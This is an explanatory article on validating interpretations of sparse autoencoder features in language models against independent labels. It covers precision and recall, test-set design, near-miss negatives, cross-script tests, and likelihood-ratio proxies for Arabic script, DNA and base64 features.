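# Building independent ground truth to validate interpretations of learned model features

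## What a feature interpretation claims and why it needs outside labels

Interpretability research studies how neural networks arrive at their outputs by examining the numbers they compute along the way. Researchers often pick out one such number and describe what it tracks, such as Arabic script in a language model or zinc-binding sites in a protein model. These descriptions are easy to produce, but nobody can check them by reading the network's parameters. One way to check a description is to have a person or program label whether the concept is present in each of a set of inputs, without consulting the network, and then count how often the labels agree with the number.

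### Features and interpretations

A language model reads text as a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers called activations, and a neuron is one position in that list. Interpreting neurons one at a time works badly because many of them respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. One proposed explanation is superposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. The network would then store each feature as a direction across many neurons, and no single neuron would represent only one feature.

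A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for pulling such mixtures apart. It is a second, small network that rewrites the list of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + … + fₙ(x)·dₙ

Here x is the list of activations at one token, b is a constant offset, each d is a fixed direction that the SAE learned in training, and each f is a number that the SAE computes from x. Training rewards a sum close to x and penalises nonzero values of f, so nearly all of them are zero on any given token. Each f is a feature. The word is also used more broadly. *Position* (2025) defines a feature as any one of the numerical values that represent an input, and a concept as a characteristic that an input may or may not have. Under that definition, a neuron is also a feature.

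Features get their labels only after this training, when a person or a language model reads texts on which a feature is active and guesses what they share. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives two easy cases. A feature active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra" seems to track mathematics, and one active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve" seems to track misspellings. The running example below comes from Bricken and colleagues, who trained an SAE with 4,096 features on a model with 512 neurons. One of its features, A/1/3450, is active on text in Arabic, Farsi and Urdu, and they interpreted it as an Arabic script feature.

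A feature's interpretation is a hypothesis about which inputs activate it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026), a survey of 138 studies, rates a description as weak evidence if it rests only on selected activating examples. To count as moderate evidence, the description must correctly predict activation on unseen text, both with and without the concept. People never test most features this way, because SAEs commonly have between 16,384 and 262,144 of them. Researchers instead have one language model write the descriptions and another grade them. Kim and colleagues call this a self-referential loop, in which the grader's mistakes may go unnoticed because its grades aren't checked against anything outside the loop.

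### What the strongest activations leave out

The quickest way to interpret a feature is to sort a large body of text by how strongly it activates the feature and read the top twenty or so passages. This leaves out passages that activate the feature only weakly and passages that don't activate it at all.

A feature's top examples may not show what it responds to at weaker activations. Bricken and colleagues warn that many neurons with mixed meanings appear to have a single meaning when one reads only their top examples. SAE features show a milder version of the problem. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, found a feature in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet whose strongest activations were nearly all references to the Golden Gate Bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic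 Interpretability* (2026) reports a similar case in an image model. Images that strongly activate one feature contain a tennis ball, but images that activate it less show green court surfaces and line markings, often with no clear ball, so a label based only on the top images would leave out the court.

Templeton and colleagues reply that the largest activations have the most impact on the model's behaviour, so interpreting those correctly matters most. That is a reasonable priority, but an interpretation such as "active on Arabic script", which includes no condition on strength, also covers the weak activations.

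The other blind spot is worse, since no amount of reading cures it. A list of activating passages, however long, contains no passage on which the feature stayed at zero. A/1/3450 is silent on some instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, although these are plainly in Arabic script. (A different feature is active in exactly those places.)

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, show how an interpretation can score well despite such gaps. In their example, a neuron is active only on "2000", but the interpretation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The scoring method they audited compares predicted and actual activations on the five passages that activate the neuron most strongly and five random ones. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages does is 1 − 0.999⁵,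 or about half a percent. The wrong interpretation therefore gets a perfect score almost every time.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how common the problem is in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*. For each feature, they showed a language model fifteen activating passages, had it write ten similar ones, and checked whether the feature was active on the new text. Of 1,347 features with high interpretability scores, 82 (around 6%) were active on half the new passages or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human judges who did not know where each passage came from rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate their feature as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of genuine activating passages. Poor writing therefore does not explain the failures, which come from the features themselves. These counts exclude features that were too rare or that often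 stopped responding when their own examples were shortened.

### Precision and recall

Suppose a test text has 10,000 tokens, 100 of them in Arabic script, and the feature is active on 80.

| | Token in Arabic script | Any other token |
|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 60 | 20 |
| Feature silent | 40 | 9,880 |

Precision, the share of activating tokens that carry the concept, is 60 out of 80, or 0.75. Recall, the share of tokens carrying the concept that activate the feature, is 60 out of 100, or 0.60. The base rate, the share of all tokens that carry the concept, is 1%. Someone who reads activating examples sees only the top row of the table, and usually only the strongest activations in it. Counting the 40 Arabic tokens that don't activate the feature requires a way to find Arabic tokens without using the feature.

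*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives an example of why any one of these numbers is misleading on its own. Six pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron is active on the first three. The interpretation "animal" has perfect precision, because everything that activates the neuron is an animal, but its recall is only 0.5. "Dog" has perfect recall but a precision of 0.67. Only "pet" scores 1 on both. Human raters who see only highly activating pictures cannot tell whether "pet" or "animal" is the better interpretation.

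Precision and recall are easy to confuse across papers. Some papers score the feature as a detector of the concept, as above, and others score the interpretation as a predictor of the feature, which swaps the two measures.

| Quantity | Feature as detector | Name in Bricken and colleagues and Templeton and colleagues | Name in Huang and colleagues and Oikarinen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of activating inputs that carry the concept | precision | specificity | recall |
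| Share of inputs carrying the concept that activate the feature | recall | sensitivity | precision |

"Specificity" has another meaning in medical testing, where it is the share of cases without the condition that the test correctly identifies as negative (9,880 out of 9,900 in the invented example). From here on, precision and recall describe the feature as a detector.

Huang and colleagues tested 300 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI language model, choosing only neurons whose machine-written explanations had scored at least 0.8 out of 1 under the method they were auditing. Even so, the neurons were active on 64% of the test strings that fitted the explanation (a precision of 0.64), and only half of the strings that activated them fitted it (a recall of 0.50). One neuron with the explanation "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one test sentence but inactive on "Thursday"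 in another.

### Truth about the input and truth about the feature

"Ground truth" can mean two things here, and they are easy to confuse. One is a fact about the input, such as whether a token is in Arabic script, and this is the kind that labels supply. The Unicode standard assigns each script its own ranges of character codes, so a short program can identify the script in nearly all cases, and a person who reads Arabic can check the program.

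No dataset records what A/1/3450 represents, but labels can rule out some interpretations. If the test text includes Farsi and Urdu, labels can show that "Arabic script" fits the feature better than "the Arabic language" does. The two interpretations get the same score, however, if all the Arabic script in the test text is Arabic prose. Labels also can't rule out a rival interpretation that nobody thought to test.

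A good match also doesn't establish that the feature is a unit of the network. In an experiment reviewed by Shi and colleagues, Korznikov and colleagues froze parts of their SAEs at random starting values, or held them close to those values, and trained only the rest. These SAEs scored 0.87 on a standard automated test of how well descriptions predict activations, while fully trained ones scored 0.90.

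Experimenters know the true features only when they put them there themselves. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) generate artificial activations from thousands of directions they chose and record which directions are active in each sample. They can then train an SAE on these activations and compare the features it finds with the ones they planted. They describe this as a lower-bound test, since an SAE that fails under such favourable conditions is unlikely to work on a real language model. Success is weaker evidence, because a real model's features are unknown and may follow different statistics.

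### What activates a feature and what the feature does

Saying that a feature is active on Arabic script is a claim about inputs, while saying that it makes the model more likely to write Arabic script is a claim about outputs. Labels on the input test only the first claim. To test the second, someone has to change the feature's value, run the rest of the network and see how the output changes. Bricken and colleagues did this for A/1/3450 in both directions. When they set it to zero, the model got worse at predicting Arabic characters, and when they fixed such features at a high value, the model produced text that matched the interpretation.

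Templeton and colleagues separate the two claims when they examine a feature for errors in code. The feature was active on the misspelled variable name "rihgt" in three programming languages but not on the same misspelling in English prose. They note that this shows only that the feature responds to bugs. They then forced the feature to a high value while the model read correct code, and the model produced an error message for a nonexistent error.

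A description of what activates a feature often fails to describe how the feature affects the model's output. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) scores each feature against the twenty output tokens that its direction most directly promotes. The input score is the share of the feature's top activating tokens that appear on that list, and the output score measures how far amplifying the feature raises the probability of the listed tokens. One feature, whose list consists of variants of "primary", has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of practically zero. Amplifying it strongly made the model mostly repeat the word "school". Another, whose list consists of variants of "hair", has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and moderate amplification produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair. Labels marking the word "hair" in input text would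 make this second feature look like a failure. In the Gemma 2 models examined, features rarely scored high on both measures.

An output claim also can't always be reduced to one effect. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed the same active feature in many contexts and found that the changes in the model's predictions seldom pointed in a single direction.

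The names of evaluation measures can also mislead. The *FADE* (2025) evaluation framework has four measures, called clarity, responsiveness, purity and faithfulness. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) implements these measures, computing responsiveness and purity from judgments of whether texts match the description, and faithfulness from text the model generates after an intervention on the feature. A high faithfulness score is therefore evidence for an output claim.

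### What makes a label independent

Any procedure for labelling a concept is a proxy for it and will make mistakes. A label is independent when its mistakes are unrelated to the feature's activations and to how the interpretation was written. The Unicode rule for Arabic script is independent in this sense. It mislabels spaces and full stops within Arabic sentences, because other scripts share those characters, but it does so whether or not A/1/3450 is active there. A person who marks Arabic tokens while looking at the feature's activations may make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes will tend to agree with the activations. Two measurements can also agree because they rely on the same cue. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), a study of features from a protein-structure model, an automated judge had to pick out the one example that did not belong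 with a feature's other examples. Across features, the judge's accuracy correlated at 0.52 with the feature's precision for particular amino acids. The study does not count this as independent validation, because the judge worked largely by recognising amino acids.

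## Stating the claim and choosing the test examples

An interpretation is usually a phrase of a few words, such as "legal text", and two careful people who use it to label passages will soon disagree about cases like a newspaper report of a trial. Before labelling starts, someone has to turn the phrase into a rule that settles such cases, and then find test examples on which a wrong interpretation would fail.

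### Units, thresholds, and "only" or "always"

Labels can attach to tokens, sentences or passages in text, to pixels or whole images in vision, and to residues (single amino acids in a chain) or whole proteins in biology. The natural choice is the unit for which the feature has a value. An ordinary SAE computes a feature's value at every token. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) describes SAEs that compute one value for a whole 128-token passage. The model that writes their descriptions is instructed to name a shared topic, style or intent, and not to search for a trigger token. The judging model in *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) has nearly opposite instructions, to treat the most strongly activating span as the main evidence and give no credit to a description that fits only the topic of the whole sentence. A description such as "legal text" might pass under the first set of instructions and fail under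 the second.

Labeling the wrong unit of text can make a feature look much better or worse than it is. Suppose a feature is active only on the word "plaintiff" and is tested as a detector of legal text. If the labels mark passages, its precision is high because most passages that activate it are legal text. If the labels mark every token inside a legal document, its recall is close to zero.

The claim also needs to specify whether it concerns precision, recall or both, because the label "legal text" alone could mean any of these. Precision is the relevant measure if the claim is that the feature is active only on legal text, and a recipe that activates the feature counts against that claim. If the feature is supposed to be active on all legal text, the claim is about recall, and a contract on which the feature stays at zero counts against it. Few features would satisfy either claim without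 exception, so it helps to write down a minimum precision or recall, say 0.9, and the activation level that counts as active.

### A rule for "legal text"

An ordinary SAE feature whose top examples come from statutes and contracts might be labeled "legal text". At least three token-level rules fit that phrase, and their predictions differ on every row of this table.

| Token | Lies inside a legal document | Is a legal term | Lies in a passage about law |
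|---|---|---|---|
| "the" in a criminal statute | yes | no | yes |
| "defendant" in a newspaper report of a trial | no | yes | yes |
| "raincoat" in the same report | no | no | yes |
| "plaintiff" in a list of spelling words | no | yes | no |

If the researcher means legal documents, the full rule might count a token as positive if it lies inside a statute, regulation, contract, court judgment or court filing, or inside a quotation from one. Terms of service and software licences count as contracts. News reports, novels and law textbooks are negative except where they quote such a document. The "only" claim then becomes "at least 90% of the tokens that activate the feature are positive", and the "always" claim becomes "at least 90% of positive tokens activate the feature". Two people should try the rule on a few dozen passages without seeing any activations, and the researcher should then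 add to the rule to settle any cases where they disagree.

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a loosely worded description can fail. An existing description of one feature in the language model Gemma 2 9B was "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A passage about HTML, written to fit that description, didn't activate the feature at all. A second description named the Dart programming language, and a passage written to fit it produced an activation of 135.5, well above the listed maximum of 80.6. But this passage mentioned a Dart library, a file, a class and two keywords, so it doesn't show which of these are needed to activate the feature.

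### Splitting compound descriptions

Each part of a description needs its own test. Suppose the interpretation is "contracts or statutes", the test set has 90 contracts and 10 statutes, and the feature is active on every contract and no statute. The pooled recall is 0.9, although half of the description is wrong. Scoring the parts separately gives a recall of 1 for contracts and 0 for statutes.

Descriptions that require several properties at once need a different test. For "legal text in German", the useful examples are German text that isn't legal and legal text that isn't German. If the feature is active on all German text, "legal" should be removed from the description. A protein feature described as "cysteine in a zinc-binding site" likewise needs separate tests of the residue and its surroundings. *SAEVerbalizer* allows its judge to accept a comma-separated list only if the items describe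 one property, which is a sensible rule for deciding whether to split a list.

In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) split descriptions of neurons in image models into separate concepts and test each one. They take the twenty images that activate a neuron most strongly, crop each to the region with the highest activation, group similar crops, and propose concepts for each group. They then use an image generator to make new pictures of each concept. For one neuron, the top images suggested both "curly dense coat" and "small round beards". New pictures of curly coats activated the neuron at a rate of 0.98, compared with 0.26 for beards. The beard concept looks like a mistake, though someone should first check that the generator can draw such beards.

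### Fixing the rule before seeing scores

Suppose a feature is active on 90 passages, 60 from legal documents and 30 from newspaper reports of trials. Its precision as a detector of legal text is 0.67 if the reports don't count and 1 if they do. Both definitions are reasonable, so a researcher who has already seen the activations can, in good faith, choose the one that gives the higher precision. The labels would then no longer be independent of the activations. Revising the definition after a disappointing test is fine as long as the next test uses new examples.

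Smaller decisions also need to be fixed in advance. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, had pairs of native speakers check and correct paraphrased sentences. When the two corrected a sentence differently, Karne chose between their versions by whether the sentence's number in the source dataset was even or odd, a rule set before anyone looked at the corrections. *Beyond Token Scale* keeps all 1,000 sampled features in its average score, including those whose descriptions match none of the passages that activate them. Dropping those features afterwards would have raised the average.

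### Choosing the examples

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, used a sampling plan that others could copy. They generated feature descriptions from one set of articles and tested them on another, with about 500,000 tokens in each, so no description could succeed by fitting the examples it was based on. The model that wrote the descriptions saw up to ten of the strongest examples and five from each quartile of the feature's nonzero activations. The test used up to 50 activating examples spread over the quartiles, so that it covered weak activations as well as strong ones, plus 50 random examples on which the feature was inactive.

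For a test against independent labels, some of the examples should be a random sample of the corpus, chosen without regard to activation. Only a random sample gives the base rate, and a test set that is half legal text will overstate precision on ordinary text. If the concept is rare, a random sample will contain too few positives to measure recall, and the researcher has to find more without using the feature, for instance in a court's archive. The position of the labelled token in the test window should also vary, so that it doesn't become a cue.

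Random negatives are usually too easy. Most random passages are nothing like a statute, so a feature that responds to any formal prose with numbered paragraphs could pass as a detector of legal text. Near-miss negatives share the surface traits of the concept without being instances of it. For legal text, they might include technical standards, company handbooks, academic papers full of Latin, and tennis reports that mention the court. *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* finds these negatives by searching for similar sentences, and reports that they are better at exposing wrong descriptions.

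Delisle and Tan measured how much easy negatives inflate a description's score. Their harder negatives are examples on which the feature is inactive but another feature with a similar direction is active. Using only the description, a language model had to separate activating examples from inactive ones. Its score was the chance that it ranked a random activating example above a random inactive one, so guessing would score 0.5. For randomly chosen features of standard SAEs in eight models, the scores ran from 0.70 to 0.83 with random negatives and from 0.64 to 0.71 with the harder ones. However, these examples were counted as negatives only because the feature was inactive on them, so some may contain the concept. For an independent test, near-misses should be chosen from the input alone and labeled by the written rule.

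Near-misses matter most when a concept nearly always appears with the same few words. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, argue that SAE training may favour simple cues that accompany reasoning over reasoning itself, which varies much more. They test supposed reasoning features by inserting tokens into text and by using a language model to help find counterexamples. A full test needs text that has the cue words but no reasoning, and also reasoning without the cue words. For a legal-text feature, the equivalent of the second kind would be a contract in everyday English.

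### How much the corpus and the draw change scores

Even a researcher who follows a fixed plan has to pick a corpus and draw examples from it. To find out how much these choices matter, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored SAE features in two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. A language model described each feature from up to ten strongly activating passages, and a judging model tested the description by four methods. They varied these parts of the procedure separately:

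- the corpus: the Pile (the mixed text collection on which the SAEs were trained), C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia or computer code from GitHub
- the draw: five random selections of ten passages from a feature's top hundred
- the model that wrote the description, and the wording of the description
- the SAE architecture, of which they compared three kinds

SAE architecture never accounted for more than 11% of the variation in scores. In detection, the judge separates activating passages from random ones. On Apertus, architecture accounted for 11% of the variation in detection scores, and the choice of corpus accounted for 50%. In simulation, the judge predicts the activation at each token. On Pythia, the draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores, and architecture accounted for less than 7%. A comparison of two SAE architectures on one corpus with one draw may therefore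 mostly measure the corpus and the draw.

Feature rankings were less stable than average scores. For three of the four methods, the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as two random selections would, or less. The average detection score on Pythia stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across all four corpora, so the averages didn't reveal this instability. Some disagreement between corpora is legitimate, since a feature for code may rarely activate on Wikipedia. But that can't explain much of the disagreement between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text. For simulation, their top tens overlapped only 0.68 times as much as expected by chance.

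Small samples probably explain much of this. Detection compares ten activating passages with ten random ones, and if the judge is right 70% of the time, a score from twenty passages will typically be off by about 0.1. Errors of that size cancel out in an average over hundreds of features but make a ranking of individual features unreliable. More examples per feature would help where they exist, but requiring even ten activating passages cut the number of testable features on Apertus by about half.

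Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation with several draws and distrusting a ranking if its top features overlap between draws less than twice as much as expected by chance. They also ask researchers to report the corpus, how they selected the examples, the number of draws and the model that wrote the descriptions. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited the standard suite of SAE measures, partly by rerunning it with new random seeds on an unchanged SAE, and advises against using two of them. Labels from people or programs would remove the noise that a judging model adds, but would still depend on the corpus and the draw.

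### The same meaning in two scripts

A near-miss keeps the surface and changes the meaning. The opposite test keeps the meaning and changes the surface, and Serbian suits it well, because people write the language in both Latin and Cyrillic letters and a program can convert one into the other without loss. An interpretation that names content predicts that the conversion makes no difference. (One that names a script, as with A/1/3450, predicts that rewriting Arabic in Latin letters turns the feature off.)

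Karne ran 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, along with paraphrases, through the language model Gemma 3 27B. The test covered features that were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it, and whose machine-written descriptions named some content. If such a feature was inactive on another version of the same sentence, that counted as a miss. English paraphrases and the original Russian sentences served as controls, showing how often rewording alone produced a miss. Karne also paired each sentence with an unrelated one of similar length. The features were inactive on 77% to 96% of the unrelated sentences, so they were not active on everything.

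| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53 the features missed Serbian 30.1% of the time, averaged over the two scripts, about four times as often as they missed reworded English. They missed Cyrillic Serbian 1.35 times as often as Latin-script Serbian. One feature, described as "Olympic athletes", was active on a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. Karne suggests that the features work worst on the forms that are rarest in the training text. This fits the order of the columns but has not been tested.

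The measured gap between English and Serbian is probably too large, because Karne selected features that were active on English and Russian. Karne also read each feature only at the last token of the sentence, so a feature that was active earlier could still count as a miss.

Karne found a bigger problem by reading 60 of the missed sentences by hand. The descriptions at least partly fitted 92% of the features' top examples, but the concept they named was at least partly present in only 58% of the missed sentences. In the rest, the feature had been active on the English and Russian versions even though the sentence didn't contain the concept, so its inactivity on the Serbian version wasn't a failure to detect the concept. Some cases depend on how the concept is defined. For example, one feature described as "damage" missed a sentence about water spilling over a levee, and the one-word description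 doesn't make clear whether that counts as damage. The miss rates therefore don't measure recall, which would require labels for whether each sentence contains the concept. The comparison between the two scripts is safer, because changing the script doesn't change which concepts a sentence contains.

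## Labels from likelihood ratios

Testing a feature for a rare concept on ordinary text takes millions of labelled tokens, far more than people can label by hand. If the concept is recognizable from the characters, as DNA sequences and Arabic script are, researchers can label the tokens with a short calculation instead. Bricken and colleagues estimated how much more likely each piece of text would be in, for example, a DNA sequence than in their training text as a whole, and tested four features against these estimates.

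### Two probabilities for one string

The score of a string s is

score(s) = log( P(s | concept) / P(s) )

P(s | concept) is the probability of s in text of the chosen kind, and P(s) is its probability in the training text as a whole. The score is zero if s is equally likely in both. The calculations below use natural logarithms, so a score of +2.3 means s is about ten times as likely in text of the chosen kind as in the training text overall, and −2.3 means it is about a tenth as likely.

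Most strings longer than a few tokens occur once in a corpus or never, so counting them gives no useful estimate of either probability. Bricken and colleagues used a crude model for each. For P(s), they multiplied the frequencies of the tokens in s, treating each token as independent. For the probability of s given DNA, they assumed a random sequence of the letters A, T, C and G, each with probability 1/4. Any other character gets a probability of 10⁻¹⁰, which is so low that most strings containing one score as unlikely to be DNA.

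The method is the same for base64, a way of writing binary data, such as an image, as plain text using 64 characters (upper- and lower-case letters, digits, "+" and "/"). Each character gets a probability of 1/64.

A feature's activation at a token may also depend on the tokens before it. Strings of different lengths ending at the token were therefore scored, and the highest score was kept.

### A DNA score by hand

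Suppose that each of the tokens in this table makes up one in a million tokens of the training text.

| Tokens in the string | log P(s \| DNA) | log P(s) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "TGG", "AGT" | −8.3 | −27.6 | +19.3 |
| "TGG", " AGT" (with a space in front) | −31.3 | −27.6 | −3.7 |
| "CAT" | −4.2 | −13.8 | +9.7 |

In the first row, each of the six letters contributes log(1/4), or −1.39, to the DNA term, and each of the two tokens contributes log(10⁻⁶), or −13.8, to the ordinary-text term. The string is therefore much more likely as DNA than as ordinary text. The second row differs only by a space, which adds −23.0 to the DNA term and makes the score negative.

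The third row shows a different problem. "CAT" is a possible piece of DNA, but it also appears in "CAT scan". Under this model, every three-letter token spelled from A, T, C and G has a positive score, because each makes up less than 1 in 64 of all tokens. Bricken and colleagues therefore scored only strings of at least two tokens. If an opening bracket comes before "CAT", and brackets make up one token in a hundred, the two tokens together score −8.8.

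A sequence can still have a positive score if one of its tokens starts with a space. Each three-letter token without a leading space adds 9.7 to the score, and each one with a leading space subtracts 13.4, so "TGG", "AGT", " CCA" scores +5.9. But DNA is often printed with a space before every triplet, and then each token lowers the score, so the total only falls.

### Scripts reduce to a yes/no test

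Arabic letters are not equally common, and Arabic text is not a random sequence of them, so Bricken and colleagues took another route for scripts. They used Bayes' rule, which gives

P(s | Arabic) = P(Arabic | s) · P(s) / P(Arabic)

Dividing both sides by P(s) removes it from the calculation:

score(s) = log( P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic) )

P(Arabic) is the share of the training text in Arabic script, estimated from a sample. P(Arabic | s) is set to 1 if every character of s lies in a Unicode block for Arabic script, and to 10⁻¹⁰ otherwise.

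A string of complete characters can have only two scores. About 0.13% of the training tokens are in Arabic script, so an all-Arabic string scores log(1/0.0013), or about +6.6, and any other string scores about −16.4. The string's length and the frequencies of its tokens don't affect the score, so the likelihood ratio is equivalent to a Unicode check for whether the string is entirely in Arabic script.

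A single Arabic letter and a page of Arabic both score +6.6, even though one reason for scoring strings of several lengths was that the Arabic feature might be more strongly active towards the end of a long Arabic passage. The DNA score does rise with length.

The exception is a token that holds only part of a character. The tokenizer splits many Arabic characters into two single-byte tokens. For example, ث becomes a token for the byte d8 followed by one for the byte ab, and neither byte is an Arabic character on its own. For a single partial token, the estimate is the share of its randomly sampled occurrences that belonged to the script. A byte that belonged to an Arabic character in 1% of its occurrences would score log(0.01/0.0013), or about +2.0, and with a cutoff at zero the proxy would label it as Arabic everywhere. The score for the second byte of ث doesn't depend on this estimate,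 because the two bytes together form a complete Arabic character and get the full score.

### Why a logarithm

Bricken and colleagues chose log-likelihoods because they expected training to favour features that track them. They expected this because features interact linearly with the logits, the raw scores that a language model computes for every possible next token and exponentiates to get probabilities.

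A small example makes the intuition concrete. Suppose that some token y occurs only in Arabic text, and that its probability depends only on whether the text is Arabic. Then

log P(y | text so far) = log P(y | Arabic) + log P(Arabic | text so far)

The last term is the same for every Arabic token, so a feature that tracked it could raise all their logits by the right amount at once.

That last term is the log-posterior, the logarithm of the probability of the concept given the text. By Bayes' rule, an exact likelihood-ratio score equals the log-posterior minus the constant log P(concept). A probability can't exceed 1, so an exact score can't exceed log(1/P(concept)). The Arabic score is at this limit, and the DNA score exceeds it. A score of +19.3 would be possible only if DNA made up less than about four billionths of the training text. The error is in P(s). Multiplying token frequencies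 ignores that DNA tokens come in runs, which makes "AGT" much more common after "TGG" than elsewhere.

The size of a DNA score is therefore not worth interpreting, but its sign still separates DNA from most other text. Bricken and colleagues reduced the DNA score to its sign because the scores fell into two distinct groups.

Later theory, stated in terms of posteriors, gives their intuition some support. In *I Predict Therefore I Am*, Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025) model text as generated by hidden concepts, each with a fixed set of possible values. They prove that a model trained to predict the next token will represent text approximately as a linear mixture of the concepts' log-posteriors. The proof assumes that the text nearly determines which concepts are present, and that different next tokens imply nearly the same probabilities for the concepts. The second assumption fits scripts poorly,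 since a single Arabic letter identifies the script, but it has to hold only for a suitable set of tokens. The theorem also describes the model's whole representation, which mixes many concepts, so it doesn't show that any single SAE feature tracks a single concept.

In *Concept Component Analysis*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) propose a way to undo the mixing and recover each log-posterior. They note that a log-posterior is zero when the concept is certain, whereas an SAE feature is zero when it is inactive. The likelihood-ratio score, with negative values set to zero, behaves more like an SAE feature. It is positive when the text makes the concept more likely than usual and zero otherwise.

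### How the four features scored

For each of the four concepts, Bricken and colleagues mainly studied the feature most active on it, so these results describe the best match among 4,096 features. They prioritized precision because activity on clearly unrelated text is the usual sign that a neuron has several meanings.

The Arabic feature, A/1/3450, passed that test well. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active, an enrichment of about 620 times. Precision rose from 25% where the feature was barely active to 98% where its activation was above 5. Most of the feature's total activation, summed over tokens, came from Arabic script.

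They also computed the correlation between each feature's activations and its proxy. A correlation of 1 means the two rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means they have no linear relation. False positives and misses both lower the correlation.

| Concept | Feature | Correlation with proxy | Main reasons for the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA | A/1/2937 | 0.80 | Proxy too narrow |
| Arabic script | A/1/3450 | 0.74 | Other features cover part of the script |
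| Hebrew script | A/1/416 | 0.55 | Other features cover part of the script; proxy excludes spaces and punctuation |
| Base64 | A/1/2357 | 0.38 | Proxy too broad; other features cover part of the concept |

Each number in this table depends on the faults of a different proxy as well as on the feature, so the table can't be used to rank the features. The base64 feature may be no worse a detector than the DNA feature.

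### A proxy that is too narrow

The DNA proxy misses sequences that contain spaces, punctuation or missing bases. To see how much this mattered, Bricken and colleagues read random examples at four levels of activation, including zero. In all but two of the disagreements between the feature and the proxy, the feature was active on real DNA written with characters outside the proxy's four letters, such as the space in "TGG AGT" from the calculation above.

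One of the more debatable disagreements involved the string "5'-TCT", in which 5' marks one end of a DNA strand. The feature was active on the apostrophe and hyphen, which are not DNA. The researchers nevertheless counted this as sensible, because DNA should come next and because switching the feature off made the model worse at predicting the following letters. That is a fair point about what the feature does, but it changes the claim being tested from "this token is part of a DNA sequence" to "DNA is about to follow".

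In the opposite kind of disagreement, the proxy was positive but the feature was inactive. The text was DNA, and the feature became active on the next token. The feature may stay at zero for the first few tokens of a sequence, which lowers recall, though only slightly in a long sequence.

All ten random examples with activations above 6 were DNA. Together with the disagreements, this suggests that the correlation of 0.80 understates how well the feature detects DNA. It is unclear by how much, because they read only a few examples and did not recompute the correlation with a better proxy. The proxy could be improved by treating the space as an ordinary character of printed DNA. If the space had a probability of 5%, "TGG AGT" would score about +16 instead of −3.7. The improved proxy would then need testing on new text.

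### A proxy that is too broad

The base64 proxy has the opposite fault. Its 64 characters include all the letters and digits, so many other kinds of text qualify. Ordinary English is mostly excluded because it contains spaces and its words are common, but unusual strings without spaces are not. For example, under the same one-in-a-million assumption, the DNA tokens "TGG" and "AGT" score +2.7 as base64.

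Bricken and colleagues believe that this breadth explains most of the low correlation. They give the example of hexadecimal strings, which write numbers with the digits 0–9 and the letters A–F. The base64 proxy gives these strings positive scores because they look nothing like average text, but a different feature, A/1/3817, responds to them. The error comes from comparing base64 only with the average of all text. Two rare tokens such as "3F" and "A9" score +11.0 as base64, but the same string scores +16.5 under a hexadecimal model, which gives each character a probability of 1/16.

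Comparing the two models directly would separate the formats, and P(s) would cancel. Each hexadecimal character favours the hexadecimal model by log 4, or about 1.4, while a single lower-case "z" strongly favours base64. Bricken and colleagues built proxies for hexadecimal and binary strings and found them useful, but left them out of the published analysis.

Hexadecimal is only part of the explanation, because A/1/2357 isn't the only base64 feature. It is active mainly on letters in base64 strings, while A/1/2364 is active mainly on digits. The split probably comes from the tokenizer, which would have joined two adjacent digits into one token, so the character after a single-digit token is unlikely to be a digit. A/1/2364 promotes digits as the next token much less than A/1/2357 does.

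A third feature, A/1/1544, puzzled them until they noticed that it responded strongly to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. They then decoded parts of each feature's top examples. Of the three features, only A/1/1544 had examples with stretches that decoded to readable text. A program did this check too, and it distinguished features that the likelihood ratio couldn't.

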